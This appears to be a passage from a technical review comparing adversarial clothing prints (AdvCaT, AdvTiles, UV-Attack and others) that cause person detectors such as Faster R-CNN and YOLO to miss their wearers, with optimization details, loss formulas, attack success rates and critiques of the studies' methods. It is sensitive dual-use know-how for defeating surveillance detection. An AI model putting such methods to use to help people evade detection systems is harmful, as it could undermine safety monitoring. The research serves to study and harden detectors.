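AdvCaT doesn't repeat because its optimizer works on the whole outfit at once. Garment-design software lays out the shirt and trousers as the flat pieces a tailor would cut, and a renderer uses this layout to colour the clothes on a 3D model of a person. Each spot on the layout corresponds to one spot on the body, so the optimizer can put different shapes on the chest and the left sleeve. It uses views from all around the model and spends more time on the angles at which the detector is still confident.

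The finished AdvCaT design is a placement print, so the cloth cannot be cut just anywhere. The team printed each garment piece from its own area of the layout and had the pieces sewn together in the matching positions. In *Engineering Art Nouveau*, Hwang (2016) uses the trade term "engineered print" for a design fitted to a garment's pieces so that it flows unbroken round the body.

The pattern probably also breaks at the seams. The control points colour the flat layout, where two edges that meet at a seam may lie far apart, so a green patch can end abruptly at the side of the shirt. This should barely affect the pattern's appearance, because ordinary camouflage also breaks at seams.

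Even a well-sewn print moves on the body because cloth slides and twists as the wearer walks. The print therefore has to be optimized on shifted versions of itself, but shifting the flat layout causes errors near the edges. A spot beside the side seam may land on blank background or on an unrelated piece next to it in the layout. In a trial with a mild shift, black background appeared on the front of the rendered shirt and colour from the back appeared on the sleeves.

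Hu, Chu and colleagues solved this with a second layout in which the edges that share a seam are joined. They made it by gradually pulling matching edges together, while springy triangles of simulated cloth resisted the distortion. For each pixel in the rendered image, the method:

1. finds the corresponding point on the joined layout,
2. shifts it with a TPS warp,
3. looks up where the shifted point lies on the original pieces, and
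4. takes the colour from there.

A pixel near the side seam can now take its colour from the back piece, as it might when a real shirt twists. The joined layout can't replace the original because it stretches some areas and squeezes others, and a tailor couldn't sew a shirt from it.

Like toroidal cropping, the warp lets the optimization account for what lies across a join. AdvCaT's warp covers only small shifts of the print from its intended place, whereas toroidal cropping covers cloth that starts at any point in the repeating texture.

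### Tests on real clothes

The team made three outfits: one in random camouflage, one in AdvCaT optimized without simulated movement of the cloth, and one in the full version. They filmed three people between 175 and 178 cm tall in each outfit, much as in the AdvTexture tests but with the camera 3 metres away and 1.55 metres high, and again got 192 frames per outfit. The detector was Faster R-CNN with a confidence threshold of 0.5. Any "person" box with an IoU of at least 0.1 counted as a detection, which is a stricter test of the attack than the 0.5 used for the AdvTexture films.

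The full version had an ASR of 85.94%, the version without simulated movement 19.27%, and random camouflage 0%. Simulating movement was therefore responsible for most of the print's success on a real person. The full version combined the shifts across seams with a separate three-dimensional warp of the body and clothes. In simulation, the shifts alone kept the ASR high under strong deformation, but the warp alone did not, so the shifts probably accounted for most of the improvement.

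The place hardly mattered, with an ASR of 86.46% indoors and 85.42% outdoors. At distances under 4 metres, it stayed above 61.5%.

Hu, Chu and colleagues describe the attack as strong across viewing angles, but they plot the results by angle without listing values. The overall score limits how often the attack could have failed across any wide range of angles. Faster R-CNN detected the wearer in 27 of the 192 frames. If the frames were evenly spaced, a quarter of the turn contains 48, so even if all 27 detections fell in the same quarter, the outfit would have worked in 44% of the frames there. When Wang and colleagues used AdvCaT as a baseline in 2026, its ASR was 73.6% against YOLOv5 in simulation and varied widely with angle on real clothes.

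All the filmed results from 2023 are for Faster R-CNN. Results for other detectors come only from rendered images and are averaged over all viewing angles. Deformable DETR, like DETR, is built on transformers.

| Detector attacked | Random camouflage | Made for Faster R-CNN | Made for YOLOv3 | Made for Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.9% | 99.4% | 23.7% | 71.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 3.3% | 28.2% | 94.6% | 23.3% |
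| Deformable DETR | 5.8% | 65.1% | 27.3% | 88.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.5% | 92.2% | 12.7% | 44.0% |
| YOLOv2 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| DETR | 5.0% | 36.1% | 15.6% | 48.2% |

AdvCaT patterns work well against the detector they were made for, but their effect on other detectors varies. As with AdvTexture, the version made for Faster R-CNN transfers very well to the closely related Mask R-CNN but poorly to YOLOv3. Removing the repetition did not obviously improve transfer.

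The camouflage also remained effective when looser boxes counted as detections. Against Faster R-CNN in simulation, AdvCaT's ASR was 99.5% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 99.2% at 0.1 and 95.2% at 0.01. AdvTexture had already lost most of its success at 0.1. So a print can look ordinary and still be effective. However, AdvCaT's advantage can't be attributed to its lack of repetition, because it was optimized on rendered outfits much like those in the test, while AdvTexture was optimized on flat crops pasted into photographs.

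### What 93 people made of eight T-shirts

To measure how natural the print looked, Hu, Chu and colleagues recruited 93 people aged 18 to 57 (average 30). Each person saw eight pictures of T-shirts in random order on one scrolling page and scored each picture from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural"). The pictures used the same computer model of a shirt and differed only in the pattern.

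| T-shirt | Mean score | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Common texture | 6.08 | 1.00 |
| Common camouflage | 5.05 | 1.39 |
| AdvCaT, made for Faster R-CNN | 4.89 | 1.39 |
| NatPatch | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| Thys patch | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| Xu patch | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| AdvTexture, made for YOLO | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| AdvTexture, made for Faster R-CNN | 1.69 | 0.95 |

AdvCaT scored more than two points higher for naturalness than every other adversarial pattern, a gap far too large to be chance. Its score was within 0.16 points of ordinary camouflage. With 93 raters and a spread of 1.39, that difference could easily be chance, so the study gives no good evidence that people can tell the two apart by how natural they look. The paper also calls AdvCaT's score close to that of daily clothes, which is fair for camouflage but overstates the similarity to the common texture, which scored 1.19 points higher.

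The study can't separate the effect of repetition from that of strange colours and shapes, because no pair of pictures showed the same design with and without a repeat. The two AdvTexture shirts came last, which seems to support the argument against repetition, but the Xu patch, designed as a single image, scored almost the same. If the raters saw that patch tiled, as in the team's attack tests, the repeat could partly explain its low score. If they saw it once on the chest, a pattern without any repeat looked about as unnatural as AdvTexture. Showing NatPatch both tiled and as a single image would have tested the dog's-head argument directly.

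### Looking natural and going unnoticed

People who judged pictures of AdvCaT rated its pattern about as natural as ordinary camouflage. Their scores don't measure whether a passer-by would notice the wearer. A bright football shirt looks natural but is easy to spot across a street. Someone hurrying for a train might not notice an odd print, even if they would rate it as unnatural when asked to study it.

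Showing the eight shirts on one page may also have raised AdvCaT's score. Five of the others were adversarial designs that scored below 3, and almost any familiar pattern looks good next to them. Ordinary camouflage had the same advantage, so its comparison with AdvCaT is more reliable than AdvCaT's absolute score of 4.89.

A larger study of vehicles suggests that viewing conditions also affect how natural adversarial patterns look. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 126 people rated 2,688 simulated images of cars, some with adversarial paint, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Changing only the conditions, such as distance, camera angle and light, improved naturalness by up to 34.73%. The cars generally looked more natural from further away. One attack looked less natural than another overall,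 but more natural at a distance of 10 metres and from some angles.

There is little reason to think a shirt's score would be more stable than a car's. A single picture of a shirt can't show how the print looks from across a road or when it creases. Li and colleagues also found that people gave lower scores when their gaze settled more on the car. This hints at a link between looking unnatural and drawing attention, though the raters had been asked to look at the images.

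To test whether AdvCaT gets noticed, researchers could show a film of a busy street to people who don't know the study's purpose, with one walker in AdvCaT, ordinary camouflage or plain clothes, and ask afterwards whom they remembered. The walker should wear the whole outfit, because the earlier raters judged only a T-shirt, while the filmed attack also used matching trousers. A person in camouflage from neck to ankle may attract attention in a city even if the clothes are shop-bought.

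## AdvTiles: camouflage assembled from a set of small tiles

AdvCaT has no repeating unit, so the optimizer must compute every part of the print separately. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a compromise called AdvTiles, a camouflage for a T-shirt and trousers made from 76 small square tiles. Each tile is 64 pixels wide and can appear many times, but the tiles follow no fixed order. The optimizer adjusts both the tiles and their placement.

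Wang and colleagues argue that a print optimized as a whole depends on staying intact, so creases or an arm across the chest can weaken it. They expect small tiles, each with its own settings, to keep some local effect when that happens.

### Which tiles may touch

Computer graphics has long used tiles with matching edges. *Wang Tiles for Image and Texture Generation* (Cohen, Shade and colleagues, 2003) used them to cover virtual landscapes, such as a field of sunflowers, without obvious repetition. The tiles are named after the logician Hao Wang, who is not an AdvTiles author.

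Each edge of a tile has a label, and two tiles may touch only if the labels on their shared edge agree. AdvTiles gives every tile four labels, one per side. Suppose a label stands for the colour at the middle of an edge, and four tiles form a square:

| Position | Left | Right | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | green | brown | green | green |
| Top right | brown | green | brown | brown |
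| Bottom left | brown | green | green | brown |
| Bottom right | green | brown | brown | green |

The two top tiles meet at a brown edge and the two bottom tiles at a green one. The two left tiles meet at a green edge and the two right tiles at a brown one, so all four joins match. If the optimizer swapped the bottom tiles, they would still match each other, but neither would match the tile above it.

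The edge labels allow this square to become a repeating unit, but don't require it. Copies match when placed side by side, but not when one is directly below another. Shifting every second row of squares sideways by one tile fixes that.

Cohen and colleagues place their tiles row by row, choosing at random among those that fit the tile above and the tile to the left. If at least two tiles fit every combination, there is always a tile to place and the pattern doesn't repeat at regular intervals. Eight tiles are enough for two labels, and a set of 76 could meet the same condition with up to six labels.

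AdvTiles does not guarantee that neighbouring tiles match. The optimizer scores the tiles for each cell of the grid, and a penalty discourages mismatches. Wang and colleagues do not report how many joins match in the finished print.

Edge labels also don't control the corners. Cohen and colleagues point out that a shape lying across a corner would have to appear in six of their eight tiles, so viewers would see it repeat. Labelling the corners too avoids this but requires at least 64 tiles. Wang and colleagues describe no corner labels, so a shape much larger than a tile can only form where patches happen to line up across several edges.

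### What the optimizer can change

The camouflage colours come from a fixed list. Within each tile, the optimizer can change four properties:

- the horizontal and vertical position of the coloured regions
- the sharpness of the transition between them
- the waviness of their outlines
- the share of the tile that each colour covers

That makes at least five numbers per tile, since position needs two, or 380 for the whole set. The layout needs many more because every cell has a score for every tile. Even a 10 by 10 grid has 7,600 scores, so most of the numbers the optimizer adjusts control where the tiles go.

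All copies of a tile share the same settings. Widening a brown patch on the chest also widens it wherever else that tile appears, so a change that helps on the chest is only worthwhile if it helps overall. AdvTiles resembles a repeating texture in that the same local shapes recur across the clothes.

### Choosing one tile for each cell

To pick one tile for each cell, AdvTiles uses a variant of Gumbel-softmax called the straight-through estimator. With scores Z for a cell and random noise g, the tiles' probabilities are

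P = softmax((Z + g) / τ)

Suppose three tiles have totals of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. With the temperature τ at 1, their probabilities are 55%, 33% and 12%. Ordinary Gumbel-softmax would blend the three tiles in those proportions. The straight-through version shows the detector only the first tile, but calculates the gradient from the probabilities:

Ĥ = sg(H − P) + P

Here H is 1 for the chosen tile and 0 for the others. The stop-gradient function, sg, treats H − P as a constant during differentiation. Ĥ therefore has the same value as H but the gradient of P, so training can raise or lower the scores of all three tiles.

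This signal is approximate because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen tile, and therefore the picture, unchanged. Wang and colleagues gradually lower τ to bring the probabilities closer to the hard choice.

### Penalties for edges, seams and variety

The full loss has four terms:

L = L_det + 0.5 L_edge + 0.5 L_div + 0.3 L_seam

L_det is the detector's confidence in the "person" box that best overlaps the wearer, added up over the images. AdvCaT uses the same measure.

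L_edge penalizes mismatched labels. If every cell has settled on a tile and each join either matches or doesn't, it is

L_edge = 1 − ½ (share of vertical joins that match + share of horizontal joins that match)

The square above has an L_edge of 0. Swapping its bottom tiles breaks both vertical joins and raises the value to 0.5. While cells are still undecided, the formula uses the expected share of matches instead.

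On a large grid, a single mismatch adds little to the loss. A grid of 16 by 16 cells has 240 joins in each direction, so one mismatch adds about 0.001 to the weighted loss. Other penalties aside, a mismatch lowers the total loss if it reduces the detector's confidence by more than that in just one image. Some broken edges may therefore remain in the final print.

L_seam is the average colour difference between pixels on opposite sides of a tile boundary. It is needed because two edges with the same label can still meet in different colours or at slightly different heights.

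L_div encourages variety. It compares the entropy of tile use with its maximum:

L_div = 1 − (−Σ uᵢ log uᵢ) / log 76

where uᵢ is the average share of cells that use tile i. One tile repeated everywhere gets the worst value, 1. Four tiles used equally get 0.68, and all 76 used equally get 0. The term looks only at how often each tile appears and ignores the arrangement, so a block of 76 different tiles repeated across the cloth would also get a perfect score. AdvTiles has no term that forbids a visible period, although nothing in the method creates one either.

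Wang and colleagues did not test the method with each penalty removed, so we don't know how much the matching edges weaken the attack. Knowing this would help in judging the trade-off between attack strength and appearance.

They varied the size and number of the tiles. Of the sizes tested, 64 pixels gave the highest ASR, about 93.8%. In a separate test of the number of tiles, 76 tiles gave the highest ASR, about 91.5%, and larger sets took longer to train without improving it. At the reported 71.5 seconds per pass for 64-pixel tiles, the full 800 passes would take about 16 hours.

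### Would the cloth work if cut elsewhere?

The optimizer arranges the tiles on a flat map of one T-shirt and one pair of trousers. It then wraps this map around a model of a person made by 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds an image from many small, soft-edged blobs. The training images vary the viewpoint, the size of the person and the lighting, and their backgrounds are streets in sun, rain, dusk and darkness.

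Each cell of the map therefore has a particular place on the body, so AdvTiles is a placement print, like AdvCaT. Hu and colleagues made several kinds of garment from the same AdvTexture cloth, but the AdvTiles pattern is not optimized for use across different garments.

It might still work because the tiles recur. If individual tiles lower the detector's confidence, their exact order shouldn't matter much. But most of the adjustable numbers describe the layout, so the optimizer may have found arrangements of ten or twenty tiles that work only together and only on the chest.

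*AdvReal* tested AdvCaT in simulation and found an ASR below 1% against all eight detectors, including Faster R-CNN. The test used a long-sleeved top and trousers, whereas AdvCaT's designers had optimized it for a T-shirt and trousers. *AdvReal* attributes the failure to training that did not account for realistic body sizes and lighting, but the print may also have failed because it no longer sat where its designers had intended.

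The real AdvTiles clothes provide some evidence in the other direction. Wang and colleagues kept the shape of their digital model fixed and describe no simulated wrinkles or shifts of the cloth. Real shirts crease and slip, yet theirs still worked from most angles. When AdvCaT was optimized without simulated movement, its ASR on real clothes was only 19%, though that test used a different detector and a stricter overlap rule. AdvTiles may tolerate small shifts better than AdvCaT, but moving a sleeve's pattern to the chest is a much larger change.

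Wang and colleagues do not report a test with shifted or re-cut cloth. A simple test would shuffle the finished tiles, using the row-by-row method of Cohen and colleagues to keep the edges matched. If the ASR stayed high on the shuffled clothes, a mill could print non-repeating camouflage of any length and a tailor could cut it anywhere.

If it fell, the optimizer could train the tiles on a new random layout at every step, which would serve the same purpose as toroidal cropping does for a repeating unit. Random layouts would probably weaken the attack, but the size of that loss would show how much AdvTiles gains from its fixed layout.

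### Digital results

Against YOLOv5 in simulation, AdvTiles had an ASR of 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. The best tiled patch reached 97.2% in the same test. This 0.3-point gap is too small to show an advantage over repetition, because the tests of tile size and tile number gave results several points below 97.5% even at their best settings, which are also the defaults.

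The published precision and recall imply that AdvTiles produces about 8 false "person" boxes per 100 images, compared with about 31 for tiled AdvReal and 2 for AdvCaT. Even if all 8 were loose boxes around the wearer and counted as detections, AdvTiles would still have an ASR of about 90%. The precision figure is uncertain, and the low end of its published range would give an ASR of about 82%.

Wang and colleagues also report an average ASR of 86.2% across detectors, but they don't explain how they calculated it. They tested ten detectors, and the average probably covers ten patterns, each used against the detector it was made for. The results they quote for transfer to other detectors are mostly lower. A pattern made for YOLOv8 reached 75.8% against YOLOv5, 63.2% against YOLO26 and 97.2% against FCOS, another detector that finds and classifies objects in one step. The FCOS result is higher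 than one would expect from transfer alone. A score for random camouflage would make it easier to interpret, because FCOS may often give people who aren't wearing an adversarial pattern a confidence below the threshold.

Separate tests varied the distance and viewing angle. AdvTiles had an ASR of 95.9% at 3 metres and 93.0% at 6 metres, then dropped to 71.8% at 7.5 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. The detector also missed more people wearing random camouflage as they moved away, so AdvTiles' lead over that baseline shrank from 79 percentage points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres. AdvCaT fell from 65.2% to 29.1% over the same range, and at 9 metres it did slightly worse than random camouflage.

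The viewing angle made much less difference. As the camera moved around the wearer, AdvTiles stayed between 95.2% and 99.7%, while AdvCaT ranged from 19.6% to 77.0%. AdvTiles fell from 98.8% to 88.9% as the camera rose from 5 to 30 degrees above the wearer.

The AdvCaT figures are hard to reconcile with its overall score of 73.6%, which it exceeded at only one of the 15 distances and angles. Harder test images can't fully explain this, because random camouflage did better in all of these tests than in the main one. Perhaps the detector or the AdvCaT pattern was different. AdvTiles leads by a wide margin either way, but how far it leads AdvCaT is uncertain.

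### Real clothes

Wang and colleagues printed AdvTiles on real clothes and filmed them indoors and outdoors alongside AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles had an ASR above 90% at most viewing angles, while AdvCaT's results varied widely with angle. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which shows that a camouflage pattern alone did not prevent detection.

The main text of *AdvTiles* does not report how many people wore the clothes, how many frames the team analysed or how far away the camera stood. The distance is particularly important because the print's effectiveness dropped sharply beyond 6 metres in simulation. Success from all sides is impressive for a print that looks like camouflage, but the test needs to be repeated with these conditions stated.

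### Does it look like ordinary camouflage?

Since tiled patches hide the wearer almost as well in simulation, the main reason to prefer AdvTiles is its appearance. Wang and colleagues describe it as natural-looking, but they report no ratings by other people in the main text. There is better evidence that AdvCaT looks natural, because 93 people rated it about as natural as common camouflage. Those ratings don't apply to AdvTiles, which uses differently shaped patches and arranges them differently.

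The lack of visible repetition should help the texture look natural. Cohen and colleagues saw almost no repetition in areas of several hundred tiles made from only eight designs, and AdvTiles has 76. But a texture that doesn't repeat can still look artificial. Some of their textures showed faint diamond shapes where the parts of each tile met, and a few mismatched edges in AdvTiles could reveal the square grid.

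To check this, researchers could repeat the AdvCaT survey with an AdvTiles shirt, a shop-bought camouflage in the same colours, and a version of AdvTiles made without the edge and seam penalties. If people rated the version without these penalties as highly as the full version, the penalties would be unnecessary, and the tiles could be optimized for the attack without constraining their edges.

Edge-matched tiles can carry patterns other than camouflage. *Content-aware Tile Generation using Exterior Boundary Inpainting* (2024) describes how to fill them using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A designer could use such tiles for floral or paisley patterns, though nobody has yet shown that an adversarial version would work.

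## Repeating textures under movement, occlusion and distance

A shirt that fools a detector while its wearer turns slowly near the camera may stop working when they crouch, carry a bag or walk away. Hu and colleagues concluded that their AdvTexture clothes stayed effective when the wearer changed posture, but their scores come from people turning on the spot. Four later papers used AdvTexture as a baseline under harder conditions and reported attack success rates for it ranging from below 10% to 97%.

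### Repeated cloth or one pasted piece

Part of this range comes from how much of the clothing the texture covered. In the YOLOv5 tests by Wang and colleagues, AdvTexture scored far lower than AdvCaT when pasted on as a single piece (39.1% against 73.6%), but far higher than AdvCaT when repeated (96.9%).

The paper's results by distance and angle seem to cover only the pasted piece, because their labels lack the suffix that marks repeated versions elsewhere.

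| View | AdvTexture, apparently pasted | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres away | 44.4% | 16.8% |
| 6 metres away | 41.4% | 30.1% |
| 9 metres away | 39.5% | 32.2% |
| From the side (90°) | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| 5° above the wearer | 54.1% | 24.3% |
| 30° above the wearer | 30.4% | 16.4% |

AdvTexture's lead over random camouflage shrinks from 28 points at 3 metres to 7 at 9 metres. Its own results barely change with distance, but the detector misses more people in random camouflage as they move away. From the side, AdvTexture has no lead. A single patch usually behaves this way, so the figures are poor evidence about clothes covered in the repeating pattern.

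### Changing pose

In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) argue that earlier designers assumed the wearer would hardly move. They trained a neural network on video of a person to render that person in new poses. For each pixel, the network identifies the visible body part and the point on it, then looks up that point's colour in a flat image of the part. The print is stored in these flat images, separately from the body, so the same print can be rendered in any pose.

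Each pose is a list of 72 numbers. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to poses from videos and a public dataset, then drew 1,000 new poses from it for their test. A separate test kept the pose fixed. The table gives attack success rates at an IoU threshold of 0.1, with each pattern tested on the detector it was made to attack.

| Pattern | Does it repeat? | Faster R-CNN, fixed pose | Faster R-CNN, varied poses | YOLOv3, fixed pose | YOLOv3, varied poses |
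|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | Yes | 22.5% | 6.8% | 45.9% | 8.4% |
| Xu patch | Tiled | 61.0% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 10.3% |
| AdvCaT | No | 97.2% | 25.5% | 93.2% | 23.4% |
| UV-Attack | Yes | 98.4% | 85.8% | 97.2% | 88.4% |

The three older patterns each lost at least 70% of their attack success rate when the pose varied. AdvCaT lost about as much as AdvTexture although it doesn't repeat, while UV-Attack lost little although it repeats one patch across each body part, so repetition probably didn't cause the losses.

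Training explains them better. UV-Attack looks for the patch that minimizes

E[L(x(z, θ, η, τ, b))]

where x is the rendered image and L is the confidence of the "person" box that best overlaps the wearer. The average runs over random poses θ, cameras η, lights τ and backgrounds b. The optimizer adjusts z, the random numbers from which an image generator produces the patch. This is EoT with pose added to the list of things that change.

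Li and colleagues also trained a version with the same kind of image generator but only one pose. When tested in varied poses against Faster R-CNN, it had an attack success rate of 25.4%. Training on poses taken from a video raised this to 82.5%, and training on newly sampled poses raised it to 85.8%. Most of the gain came from training on varied poses, whichever way they were obtained.

The comparison with AdvTexture still favours UV-Attack, because the older methods were trained on a fixed pose and then tested on varied ones. Li and colleagues also don't say how many copies of AdvTexture's unit appear on each body part. They tiled the single patches "for fair comparisons" and treated AdvTexture as a texture that didn't need tiling, so it probably covered the clothes.

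UV-Attack had an ASR of 82% against Faster R-CNN on real long-sleeved tops and trousers worn by moving people. When Li and colleagues optimized a UV-Attack patch on one simulated person and tested it on another, its success fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and habits of movement. Anyone could wear clothes made from such cloth, but it might work best on the person it was optimized on.

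### The same baselines in another laboratory

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar renderer to design camouflage against drones. They also varied the poses, and write that training and testing conditions were consistent across methods. In their test, AdvTexture had an ASR of 62.2% against Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 17.9% in the varied-pose test by Li and colleagues. Training on varied poses could account for some of the difference.

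Other baselines scored lower instead. At a threshold of 0.1, AdvCaT fell from 25.5% in the earlier paper to 3.6%, and UV-Attack from 85.8% to 43.3%. VFACamou scored highest, at 93.0%. UV-Attack had also scored highest in its own paper, so VFACamou's lead needs independent testing.

Small differences in these results mean very little. AdvTexture's ASR against YOLOv8 falls from 28.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.01 to 26.6% at 0.1. Raising the threshold can only turn detections into misses, so the ASR could not have fallen on a fixed set of images. The test images presumably changed between thresholds.

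### Walking past a raised camera

A detector that misses someone in most frames of a video may still find them in one. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore optimized a shirt, trousers and hat over whole walking sequences, with a cloth simulator to make the garments swing and fold. Frame t gets the weight

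wₜ = exp(2Lₜ) / Σₛ exp(2Lₛ)

where Lₜ is the detector's confidence in that frame and the sum runs over the sequence. In a sequence of two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 83% of the weight. The optimizer therefore works hardest on the moments when the wearer is easiest to detect.

Zhou and colleagues compared their design with four earlier attacks in simulation, with the camera 4 metres away. AdvTexture was the most effective of the four, evading YOLOv3 in 80.7% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.3 and an IoU threshold of 0.1, compared with 40.8% for AdvCaT. The researchers used AdvTexture's official code and original settings, which suggests a repeating print, but they don't say how the print covered the garments.

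In 36.8% of the videos, YOLOv3 never detected the person wearing AdvTexture. This would almost never happen if each of the 218 frames had an independent 80.7% chance of a miss. The misses must therefore cluster, with the texture working throughout some videos and failing repeatedly in others. In one longer video, the detector's confidence swung repeatedly between low and high as the wearer walked.

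The kind of fabric made little difference. AdvTexture's success rate was 79.9% on simulated denim, 80.1% on cotton and 83.7% on chiffon, although these fabrics fold very differently. These differences are small compared with the spread among individual videos, which was about 25 points around each average, though Zhou and colleagues consider the variation between fabrics noticeable. The figures fit the expectation that a texture optimized to work from any crop should be fairly tolerant of folds.

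Their new design reached 94.7% with its hat but only 70.9% without it, which is below AdvTexture's score. They don't report whether AdvTexture also had a matching hat. If it didn't, the repeating texture may be the stronger pattern for a shirt and trousers alone.

AdvTexture's success rose from 67.1% at a camera elevation of 40 degrees to 91.7% at 70 degrees, but this may mean that it works better near eye level than from steeply above. The paper gives an elevation of about 65 degrees for its real videos, filmed from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres with the wearer initially 3 metres away. From the wearer's chest, that camera is 20 to 28 degrees above the horizontal, or 62 to 70 degrees from the vertical, so the paper's figure matches the angle from the vertical. If the simulated angles are measured the same way, 70 degrees is the view closest to eye level. *AdvSerial* avoids this ambiguity by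 stating its camera heights, 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors.

### Why the scores disagree

The table collects the ASRs for AdvTexture on the detector it was made for, including the earlier rendered test by Hu, Chu and colleagues.

| Test | Movement | Detector | ASR at IoU 0.1 | ASR at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Chu and colleagues | None | Faster R-CNN | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Varied poses | Faster R-CNN | 6.8% | 17.9% |
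| Li and colleagues | Varied poses | YOLOv3 | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | Varied poses | Faster R-CNN | 12.1% | 62.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | Varied poses | YOLOv8 | 26.6% | 26.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Walking | YOLOv3 | 80.7% | 82.3% |

Against Faster R-CNN, the overlap rule affects the ASR at least as much as movement does. Hu, Chu and colleagues also report an ASR of 87.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.3, so in about 65% of their images the best-fitting confident box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3. If such a box were inside the person's outline box, it would fill 10% to 30% of it, which is about the size of a chest.

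Repetition could make such boxes more common, because any human-like shape in the unit appears again in every copy. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem in clothes with repeating textures that they designed for long distances. The version for YOLOv5 contained small human-like figures, and its ASR fell from 76% at a threshold of 0.5 to 39% at 0.1. The ASR fell by only a few points for the Deformable DETR version, which was full of shapes like teddy-bear noses, and for the RetinaNet version, which had shapes like doughnuts. A repeating texture can therefore pass the stricter test if its motifs don't look like people.

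The two YOLOv3 results, 8.4% and 80.7% under the same overlap rule, are the hardest to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues even used a lower confidence threshold, which makes the attack harder, but their wearers only walked and their cameras covered different angles. Li and colleagues also retrained AdvTexture in their own renderer, where it reached only 45.9% with no movement, so much of its weakness there was present before the pose changed. *PADetBench*, a simulated benchmark with 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors, is designed to reduce such inconsistencies by testing every attack under the same conditions.

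### Arms and bags in front of the print

A repeating texture should cope better with crossed arms than a single patch. Suppose a shirt front is 50 cm wide and 60 cm high, and crossed forearms cover a band 20 cm high across the middle. They hide more than half of a 37 cm patch centred behind them, leaving two strips less than 9 cm high. With a texture that repeats every 16 cm, the 20 cm of cloth above the arms and the 20 cm below each show every part of the repeating unit, though the unit may start at a different point in each area.

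Printed sleeves would also show more of the pattern where the arms hide other cloth, but the pattern would lie sideways, and AdvTexture was not optimized for that.

A bag in the centre is a harder case. A 30 cm square bag leaves strips 10 cm wide at the sides and 15 cm high above and below, none of which can hold a full 16 cm unit. AdvTexture's final optimization did not include cases where no full unit is visible.

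Few measurements test this reasoning. None of the four AdvTexture re-tests reports results with an object in front of the wearer. Wang and colleagues describe AdvOcl, a 2024 design with occlusion in its title, as a way to generate patterns for everyday clothes with a diffusion model. They add that its evaluation is mainly digital and that the patterns are difficult to use in the physical world.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who removed the UV-Attack pattern from parts of the body in simulation.

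| Parts with the pattern | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23.3% | 41.2% |
| Upper body and arms | 47.4% | 64.7% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84.4% | 87.7% |

Removing the pattern from the arms alone weakened the attack by 28 points against Faster R-CNN and 21 against YOLOv3. The rest of the outfit still carried the repeating patch, so intact copies in view are not enough to keep the attack at full strength.

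A bag might weaken the attack less than leaving the arms and thighs unprinted did in Li and colleagues' test. Those unprinted areas stayed visible and could help the detector recognise a person, while a bag hides the body along with the print. A good test would film a single patch, a tiled patch, a repeating texture and plain clothes with the same bag in the same position. The plain clothes are needed because a large bag may hide some people from a detector without any adversarial print.

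### What distance does to a repeat

AdvTexture lost most of its effect by 7 metres in the 2022 tests, and its short repeat, which leaves no room for broad shapes, may be partly to blame. A little mathematics shows how quickly blur removes the shapes that do fit. Along one direction, a pattern that repeats every P centimetres is a sum of waves:

T(x) = c₀ + Σ cₖ cos(2πkx/P + φₖ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

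Here c₀ is the average colour, and cₖ and φₖ set the strength and position of each wave. The longest wave has length P, the length of one repeat. A Gaussian (smooth) blur with a standard deviation of σ centimetres on the cloth multiplies the strength of wave k by exp(−2π²k²σ²/P²). When σ is a quarter of P, the longest wave keeps 29% of its contrast and the next longest keeps less than 1%. When σ is half of P, the longest wave also keeps less than 1%.

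The width of cloth that the camera blurs together grows in proportion to distance, so doubling the length of the repeat roughly doubles the distance at which the coarsest shapes can still be made out. Each part of the image also contains more copies of the unit as distance increases. If AdvTexture's unit is about 9 pixels wide at 7 metres, as estimated earlier, one 32-pixel cell of YOLOv2's grid spans about three and a half copies.

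The Full Distance Attack of Cheng and colleagues, from 2024, begins with a better simulation of what the camera sees. For a wearer at distance d, it first mixes the image with the colour of the sky:

I_d = I e^(−βd) + S (1 − e^(−βd))

where I is the image from close up, S is the sky colour and β depends on the air. The method then imitates the blur of the lens filter and sensor, followed by the sharpening and colour changes that a camera applies automatically. Cheng and colleagues fitted the 15 unknown numbers in this simulation to photographs of printed images taken between 4 and 40 metres away.

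The first tests used single patches, printed on paper at 72 by 50 cm and held in front of the body. Averaged over seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, a patch trained by simply shrinking the image had an attack success rate (ASR) of 22% against YOLOv5. Training with the realistic simulation raised this to 65%. Tripling the random changes of colour and noise lowered the ASR of an ordinary patch from 22% to 10%, so the kind of variation used in training mattered more than the amount.

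To reconcile the different coarse shapes needed at short and long range, Cheng and colleagues changed the optimization in two ways:

- They used smaller crops for near views, so that those views mostly changed fine detail and left the overall pattern alone.
- They optimized mainly for far views first, then for near views, with a penalty on any change to a blurred copy of the pattern.

Together these raised the paper patch's ASR from 65% to 74%.

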